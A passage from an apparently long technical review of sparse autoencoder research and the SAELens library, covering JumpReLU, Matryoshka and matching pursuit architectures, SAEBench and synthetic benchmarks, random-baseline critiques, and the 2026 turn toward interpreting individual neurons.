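This creates a problem once training is over. If a user runs the second token by itself, BatchTopK keeps both 4 and 2, although it dropped the 2 when the first token was present. Whether a feature is active would then depend on the other tokens in the batch. SAELens therefore saves the SAE with a fixed threshold, estimated during training from the cutoff between kept and dropped activations. In the example, any threshold between 2 and 4 keeps the same activations that BatchTopK kept for the pair, whether the tokens are run together or separately. An SAE with such a threshold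 is a JumpReLU SAE, so the library has no separate BatchTopK class for finished SAEs. With a fixed threshold, L0 is no longer exactly $k$, and it may drift on text unlike the training data.

### JumpReLU and Anthropic's recipe

A JumpReLU SAE can learn a different threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature:

$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

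Google DeepMind's interpretability team introduced the design in a 2024 paper led by Sen Rajamanoharan, which the team announced in *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*. Their loss penalizes the number of active features, whatever their strength, which avoids shrinkage:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \mathbf{1}[z_i > \theta_i]$$

A count has no useful gradient, because moving a threshold slightly usually leaves the count unchanged and occasionally changes it by a whole unit. The team therefore used a straight-through estimator, which treats this jump as a steep ramp when computing gradients. The width of the ramp is called the bandwidth, and only tokens whose $z_i$ lies on the ramp affect the threshold.

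A narrow ramp makes learning slow and noisy because few tokens fall within it. Suppose that for one token in ten, $z_i$ lies within half a unit of the threshold, spread evenly over that range. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, an average of about 0.4 would then fall within the ramp at a bandwidth of 0.001, compared with about 20 at 0.05. Version 6 raised SAELens' default bandwidth from 0.001 to 0.05 to make thresholds more responsive.

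Even so, Chanin found DeepMind's version hard to train. In *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, he reported that it needed around 2 billion tokens, or about 490,000 steps at the usual batch size. L0 hardly changed for the first billion tokens or more, so a run that was working looked as if it was failing. He never got DeepMind's version to work in a toy model, a small artificial setting where the correct features are known.

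Anthropic had published a different recipe in January 2025, without sample code or benchmarks, and Chanin thought other researchers had mostly ignored it. It replaces the count with a smooth penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\big(4 f_i \lVert d_i \rVert\big)$$

For a direction of length one, this penalty is 0.38 at strength 0.1, 0.96 at strength 0.5 and 0.999 at strength 1. It therefore pulls weak features strongly toward zero and has almost no pull on strong ones. It is a compromise between the L1 penalty, which pulls equally on every active feature, and the count of active features, which pulls only at the threshold.

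For the rest of the recipe, SAELens uses a bandwidth of 2 and a starting threshold of 0.1, on activations scaled to a standard average length. The penalty's coefficient rises throughout training, and the learning rate falls over the last fifth. An extra term, with a coefficient of 3 × 10⁻⁶, pushes the inputs of dead features back up toward their thresholds.

Chanin found that with this recipe, L0 in a JumpReLU SAE responded to the coefficient as it does in an L1 SAE, and training no longer needed a huge number of tokens. In toy models, L0 tended to settle at the correct value over a range of coefficients, though less consistently than with L1. In the one layer compared, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs also seemed to beat BatchTopK at high L0 on sparse probing, which tests how well a few features can predict some property of a text. Chanin suspects this is because the separate thresholds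 stay near their correct values even when L0 is high.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Training an SAE to use few features per token can lead it to learn misleading ones. Suppose the model represents the word "short" as the sum of a direction for words beginning with S and a direction for its meaning. The SAE could represent the word accurately with two features, but it can lower L0 by learning one feature for the whole sum and leaving the S feature off. The result, called feature absorption, is an S feature that appears to detect words beginning with S but misses "short".

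Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, discourage it by making several reconstructions. For widths $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m_j} \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{m}$ uses only the first $m$ features. With SAELens' example widths of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384, the first 4,096 features have to reconstruct the activation by themselves as well as in company. If the S feature is among them and the special feature for "short" is not, the S feature has to fire on "short" or the smallest reconstruction suffers. Training also tends to put common, general features first, so feature 20 is usually broader than feature 20,000 would be in a larger SAE.

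SAELens added a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK in October 2025. It is slower to train because it computes extra reconstructions, and the user has to choose the widths of the nested levels. The SAELens developers consider the design the best available on many measures, but they advise against a very narrow innermost level because it is prone to feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few features merges concepts that often occur together.

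### Matching pursuit, and SAEs that use earlier tokens

The architectures so far score all the features at once. A matching pursuit SAE chooses them one at a time, using an older algorithm from signal processing. It starts with the residual $r = x - b_d$ and repeats these steps, written here for directions of length one:

$$i = \arg\max_j\, (d_j \cdot r), \qquad f_i \leftarrow f_i + d_i \cdot r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - (d_i \cdot r)\, d_i$$

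It stops when the residual is small enough, it picks the same feature again, or it reaches a step limit.

Matching pursuit has an advantage when directions overlap. Suppose $r = (3, 4)$ and the available directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their scores are 3, 5 and 4. Matching pursuit takes the second direction with strength 5, which gives exactly $(3, 4)$, and stops. A TopK encoder that used the same scores with $k = 2$ would also take the third direction and overshoot to $(3, 8)$. A trained TopK SAE can learn to score features differently, but it still doesn't subtract the first feature's contribution before choosing the second.

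Version 6.26.0 supports these SAEs, and Chanin tested them in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*. He trained SAEs with about 32,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 300 million tokens. Choosing each feature takes as much computation as a full pass through an ordinary encoder, and the choices must happen in sequence, which is inefficient on a GPU. Without a limit on the number of steps, training could take more than 100 hours on an H100, against about 2 hours for a comparable ordinary SAE. Limits of 300 or 400 steps cut training to roughly a day. Always taking exactly 85 steps made it more than three times faster still and slightly improved reconstruction.

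At matched L0 values of 85 and 265, the matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs did, but they did worse on sparse probing and showed much more feature absorption. This was a surprise, because the method's inventors had hoped it would handle general and specific features better. Chanin thinks that absorption is a way to improve reconstruction at a given L0, and that a more flexible encoder can make more use of it. He said the analysis was not rigorous, and he didn't examine what the features represented. Still, the results are a good reason not to choose an SAE on reconstruction alone, and he recommends matching pursuit mainly to people studying new architectures.

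Chanin's post sets the option `stop_on_duplicate_support` to `False`, while the documentation recommends `True`. Chanin's setting better fits the version with a fixed number of steps, since `True` allows the encoder to stop early.

Temporal SAEs depart further from the usual design by splitting an activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. They therefore need the preceding text as well as the current activation. SAELens has been able to load them since October 2025.

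### Adding an architecture

A researcher with a new training method can add it without editing the library. In SAELens' *Creating Custom SAE Architectures*, the developers build a Matryoshka version of TopK as an example:

1. Define a configuration class that extends the one for TopK, with a new name and a list of inner widths.
2. Define a training class that extends `TopKTrainingSAE`. Its `training_forward_pass` method first computes the ordinary TopK loss, then adds a reconstruction error for each inner width.
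3. Register both with `register_sae_training_class()`.

The standard runner can then train the new SAE and log each added loss. The example has 16,384 features, inner widths of 1,024 and 4,096, and $k = 20$. Each inner level keeps its own 20 strongest features, so a feature can be active in a small reconstruction but not in the full one.

The finished SAE is an ordinary TopK SAE, and other people can load it without the researcher's code. If the new method changes how a finished SAE encodes activations, the researcher also has to write and register a class for the new encoding, and users need a copy of that class.

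In July 2026, Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* reported a surge of community contributions to SAELens and thanked Chanin for keeping up with fixes and updates.

### Other training libraries, and the cost of activations

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, develops a smaller library called sparsify. It focuses on TopK SAEs, runs models through Hugging Face Transformers, and can start training with one command that names a model and a dataset. SAELens supports more architectures and has more settings to learn. The dictionary_learning library is closer to SAELens in scope and has a separate trainer for each of many architectures. In October 2025, SAELens' developers changed their Matryoshka code to match the implementation in dictionary_learning.

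By default, version 6 computes activations during training. EleutherAI once contrasted sparsify with SAELens by describing SAELens as a library that caches activations on disk, which is misleading for this version. Caching is optional, and users enable it by running `CacheActivationsRunner` beforehand and then setting `use_cached_activations=True`. It saves time when someone wants to try many settings on the same activations, but it takes a lot of disk space. The 100-million-token example would need about 410 gigabytes, at 1,024 numbers per token and four bytes per number.

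SAELens also has an experimental runner that trains several SAEs on the activations from one pass of the language model, without storing the activations on disk. If a pass takes $m$ units of compute and a training step for one SAE takes $s$, then $n$ separate runs take $n(m + s)$ per batch, and a shared run takes $m + ns$. With four SAEs and a pass that takes three times as much compute as a step, the total falls from $16s$ to $7s$.

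## Benchmarks, use in papers and the case against SAEs (December 2024 to November 2026)

Researchers who train several SAEs at once can compare them with SAELens's built-in evaluation. It runs the language model on sample text with and without each SAE, and computes L0, the reconstruction error and two scores that many SAE papers also report.

### Variance explained and loss recovered

Variance explained compares the SAE's squared error with how much the activations vary in the first place. With $\bar{x}$ for the average activation, it is

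$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always returned the average activation would score 0.

The loss-recovered score measures the effect on the model's predictions instead:

$$\frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the model's loss when zeros replace the activation. For example, if the original loss is 2.0, the SAE raises it to 2.5, and removing the activation raises it to 12, the score is 9.5 / 10 = 0.95. Despite this high score, the 0.5 rise in loss means the model gives the correct next token about 39% less probability, on a geometric average.

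Bloom had warned about this in his GPT-2 report. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that a model with one of the best SAEs inserted into its residual stream usually predicts text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda replied that converting to compute is difficult because it requires the right scaling curve for the model. He typically uses the plain change in loss, which avoids relying on a baseline that makes SAEs look better than they are.

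### SAEBench

Perfect scores on both sparsity and reconstruction wouldn't show that an SAE is useful. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited features and an L0 of 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly and explain nothing. The benchmark, first released in December 2024, therefore has eight measures. Bloom, Tigges, Chanin and Lin are among the paper's co-authors.

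| Measure | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | Replace the activation with its reconstruction and measure the model's loss |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a feature, then predict from the description which other texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier for some property of a text on only the few most relevant features |
| RAVEL | Edit features to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and check that others, such as its language, survive |
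| Feature absorption | Look for words that a first-letter feature should detect but misses |
| Unlearning | Suppress features for biology and check that the model loses that knowledge and keeps the rest |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Take a classifier that confuses, say, profession with gender, switch off the gender features, and see whether it improves |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Switch off the features for one class and check that only the classifier for that class gets worse |

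Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs in seven architectures on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. The SAEs had about 4,000 to 65,000 features and L0 values from 20 to 1,000.

Better reconstruction often did not lead to better results on other measures. When L0 was below 100, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven architectures on the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction, and BatchTopK ranked first. But for L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Their margin on absorption and SCR was 30–40%. Larger SAEs generally had better loss recovered and more interpretable features, but for most architectures they did worse on absorption and SCR.

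The Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia 160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographics only weakly. Sparse probing scores fell in a narrow range for all the SAEs, though every SAE beat the 0.65 scored by a classifier that used individual numbers from the residual stream. No value of L0 was best for everything, so Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise.

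Some of these measures turned out to be poor. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the random seed. He used the spread to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, with one run each, before the difference is likely to be real. The table includes sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

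| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The smallest difference that TPP can reliably detect is nearly as large as the score itself. When the test switched off 50 or more features, TPP scores also fell during training for every SAE tested. On synthetic data, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. He recommends that researchers stop using both TPP and SCR.

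He then compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting, training each from three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the settings, and four of those measured reconstruction. So SAEBench can separate very different architectures, but when a researcher uses it to choose between small variations, the result depends mostly on the random seed. Two of the five measures behind the case for Matryoshka SAEs no longer support it. RAVEL, which is among the least noisy, still does, as do experiments on synthetic data.

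### Synthetic data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, which is why SAEBench has to rely on indirect tests. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, extended SAELens with tools that make artificial activations from features the researcher has chosen. The standard version has 16,384 features, each with a random direction $d_i$ in 768 dimensions and a probability $p_i$ of being active. To make one activation, the program does the following:

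1. It draws a number $g_i$ for each feature from a standard normal distribution, with some correlation between features. Feature $i$ is active if $g_i$ exceeds a threshold set by $p_i$. For a feature that should be active 1% of the time, the threshold is about 2.33.
2. It gives each active feature a strength $c_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \epsilon_i)$, where $\epsilon_i$ is another random draw. The averages $\mu_i$ run from 5 for the most common features down to 4 for the rarest.
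3. It applies a hierarchy. A "golden retriever" feature can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active, and two children of the same parent can't be active together.
4. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds everything up, with a fixed offset: $x = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$.

About 34 features are active at a time. The SAE receives only $x$, but the researcher knows every $d_i$ and $c_i$ and can check directly whether the SAE recovered them.

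One score, F1, treats each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature whose direction it matches best. Precision ($P$) is the share of the SAE feature's activations that occur when the true feature is active, and recall ($R$) is the share of the true feature's activations that the SAE feature detects. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, so a detector with precision 0.90 and recall 0.86 has an F1 of 0.88.

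Matryoshka SAEs reached that average, which was also the best of the five architectures. They matched the true directions best too, despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs showed the opposite pattern, as they had on Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were close to each other on all three measures, and the fifth type was the standard L1 SAE. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, which made the feature directions overlap more, matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but found the true features less well. Their flexible encoder was apparently using accidental overlaps to fit activations with the wrong features.

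Supervised classifiers, trained with the correct labels, reached an F1 of 0.974. The features here are linear directions by design, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the gap to the SAEs and their training rather than to a flaw in the theory that models store concepts as directions. The SAEs had only 4,096 features to represent 16,384, but they argue that real SAEs are always too small as well, and that a good design should work despite this.

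An experiment with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, supports them. Chanin told Claude to improve the SAEs' performance on the benchmark and left it running overnight. By morning the F1 score had risen from 0.88 to 0.95, closing about three quarters of the gap with the supervised classifiers. But Claude could check its attempts against the true features, which isn't possible with a real model, and improvements fitted to this artificial data may not carry over to one.

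In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) used synthetic data to test whether it helps to undo the unequal scaling that a model's output layer applies to different directions. Undoing it raised the match with the true directions from 0.50 to 0.84 on data generated in one way, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 on data generated in another.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues got much worse results than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. They put 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with some far more common than others. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the features, while TopK found 43%. This test was harder because active features interfered more with each other. If $k$ features with random directions and equal strengths are active in $D$ dimensions, the others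 disturb the reading of any one by roughly $\sqrt{(k-1)/D}$ of its strength, which is 0.44 in this data and 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. Still, 71% would look respectable on a real model, where no one could see how many features were missing.

### What researchers use the library for

Some researchers modify SAELens's training code. Lucy Farnik, who had fixed the shuffling in the activation buffer, built Jacobian SAEs on it with colleagues in 2025. This method trains one SAE on a layer's input and another on its output. It penalizes the derivatives of the output features with respect to the input features, so that each output feature depends on only a few input features. The aim is to simplify the layer's computation as well as its activations.

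Other work uses existing SAEs. SAEBench can load them by name from SAELens's registry, which includes the Gemma Scope SAE in Chanin's audit. Korznikov and colleagues reported evaluation results on SynthSAEBench and on their own synthetic data.

Some researchers instead train SAEs with another library, dictionary_learning. Karvonen and colleagues used it to train the SAEBench SAEs, even though three SAELens maintainers co-wrote the paper. Korznikov and colleagues also used it.

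### Steering and simple baselines

*AxBench* (2025) tests steering, which means pushing a model to write about a chosen concept. SAEs did worse than simple alternatives, such as asking for the concept in the prompt. Another alternative was to take the average activation on texts with the concept, subtract the average on texts without it, and add the difference to the model's activations.

SAEs also did poorly at classification. As Chanin recounts, Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that classifiers built on SAE features did worse than plain logistic regression, even when data were scarce or labels were wrong. Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result on a safety-related task that year and made SAE research a lower priority.

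Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call *Steering LLMs?* a partial rebuttal of AxBench. When they chose and labeled features with a supervised procedure, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. So the SAEs already contained useful directions, and a large part of the problem was finding them. Supervision gives up some of the appeal of SAEs, which is that they find concepts nobody has labeled. But the parts of the procedure that relied only on interpreting features also picked features with a surprisingly strong effect on the output.

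AxBench starts from a list of concepts, so its results are good evidence that a supervised method is usually the better choice when a researcher already knows what to look for and has examples. They are weaker evidence about using SAEs to discover something unexpected.

### Random baselines

The February 2026 paper by Korznikov and colleagues raises a more basic doubt. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with parts of the network fixed at random values. If the usual scores measure what an SAE has learned, these should do far worse than ordinary SAEs. Their headline figures are close:

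| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baselines differ a lot in how random they are, though. The 0.79 for variance explained comes from a "soft-frozen" SAE, whose feature directions could move during training as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Directions can still learn a lot under this constraint. One that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its start can reach 0.6 with a target at right angles to that start, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

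When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, variance explained fell to 0.58, and RAVEL to between 0.57 and 0.62. Freezing the encoder instead gave 0.60 and 0.63 respectively. These two measures can therefore be used to distinguish a trained SAE from a random one. Sparse probing is weaker at this. With fully frozen directions, a BatchTopK SAE scored 0.70, the same as an ordinarily trained one. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance. The 0.03 gap in the table is also smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin's audit requires for single runs.

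Korznikov and colleagues say their paper is a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. That seems right. Their fully frozen baselines would be an easy check for any new architecture.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper points out that SAEs, like several other methods, can produce plausible explanations even of a language model with random, untrained weights. A convincing feature dashboard is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature.

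These doubts apply equally to SAEs from any library, so they are not criticisms of SAELens. A mistake in converting someone's weights, by contrast, would be a fault in the library.

### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups challenged the belief that had made SAEs popular, that individual neurons are impossible to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a transformer can be described as sparsely with the neurons in its MLP layers as with SAE features.

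Goodfire went further in the autumn with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, had misread the early evidence for superposition. He thinks a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs usually grow out of one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He says these figures depend on how weak an activation one counts and what one considers a single thing.

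The follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), has a SAELens maintainer, Curt Tigges, as its first author and studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by 2.9%. As a loose comparison, Bloom's layer 8 SAE raised GPT-2 small's loss by about 4.5%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons. With these descriptions, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling passages that activated a neuron from random text. This test is easy because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron. In a harder test, the judge predicted how strongly a neuron activated on each token when the neuron was highly active. Using the predictions in place of the neuron's activations undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

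Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in the company's Fellows Program, studied what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron promotes the token "John" both when the text calls for the Gospel writer and when it calls for John the Ripper, an unrelated password-cracking program. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. In *Part 2*, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

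If these results hold up, they remove much of the reason for training an SAE on an MLP layer, since neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Neurons don't replace SAEs on the residual stream, such as Bloom's, because the residual stream has no neurons. The evidence is also mostly about strong activations, which are the easiest to explain. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a forum post replying to Goodfire, adds that interpretability research was supposed to help explain and anticipate harmful behavior in unfamiliar situations. Clear explanations on ordinary text may not be enough for that.

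Work on SAEs has continued. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* included another Fellows Program project, which introduced turn-averaged SAEs. But on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of breaking models down into components. The team now favors work likely to help with safety within 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

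### Neuronpedia's interp-engine

Neuronpedia has also expanded beyond SAEs. On 31 August 2026, Lin released interp-engine, which now runs all of the site's production work, including activations, steering and circuit tracing (*Introducing: interp-engine*, 2026). It also runs natural language autoencoders, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced in May 2026. These turn an activation into a written description and then reconstruct the activation from the text, so the user reads sentences instead of a list of features.

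interp-engine builds on vLLM, a program for running language models quickly, and gives every supported model the same 34 hook points. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers on a large model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This overlaps with SAELens's `HookedSAETransformer`.

It doesn't obviously replace the rest of SAELens. Neuronpedia needs the SAE's encoder weights as well as the model's activations to show how strongly a feature activates on a visitor's text. SAELens's registry and loaders supply those weights in a common format. In January Neuronpedia was still using SAELens heavily. Lin doesn't mention SAELens in the August announcement, so it's unclear whether the site still uses it to load SAEs and build their dashboards.
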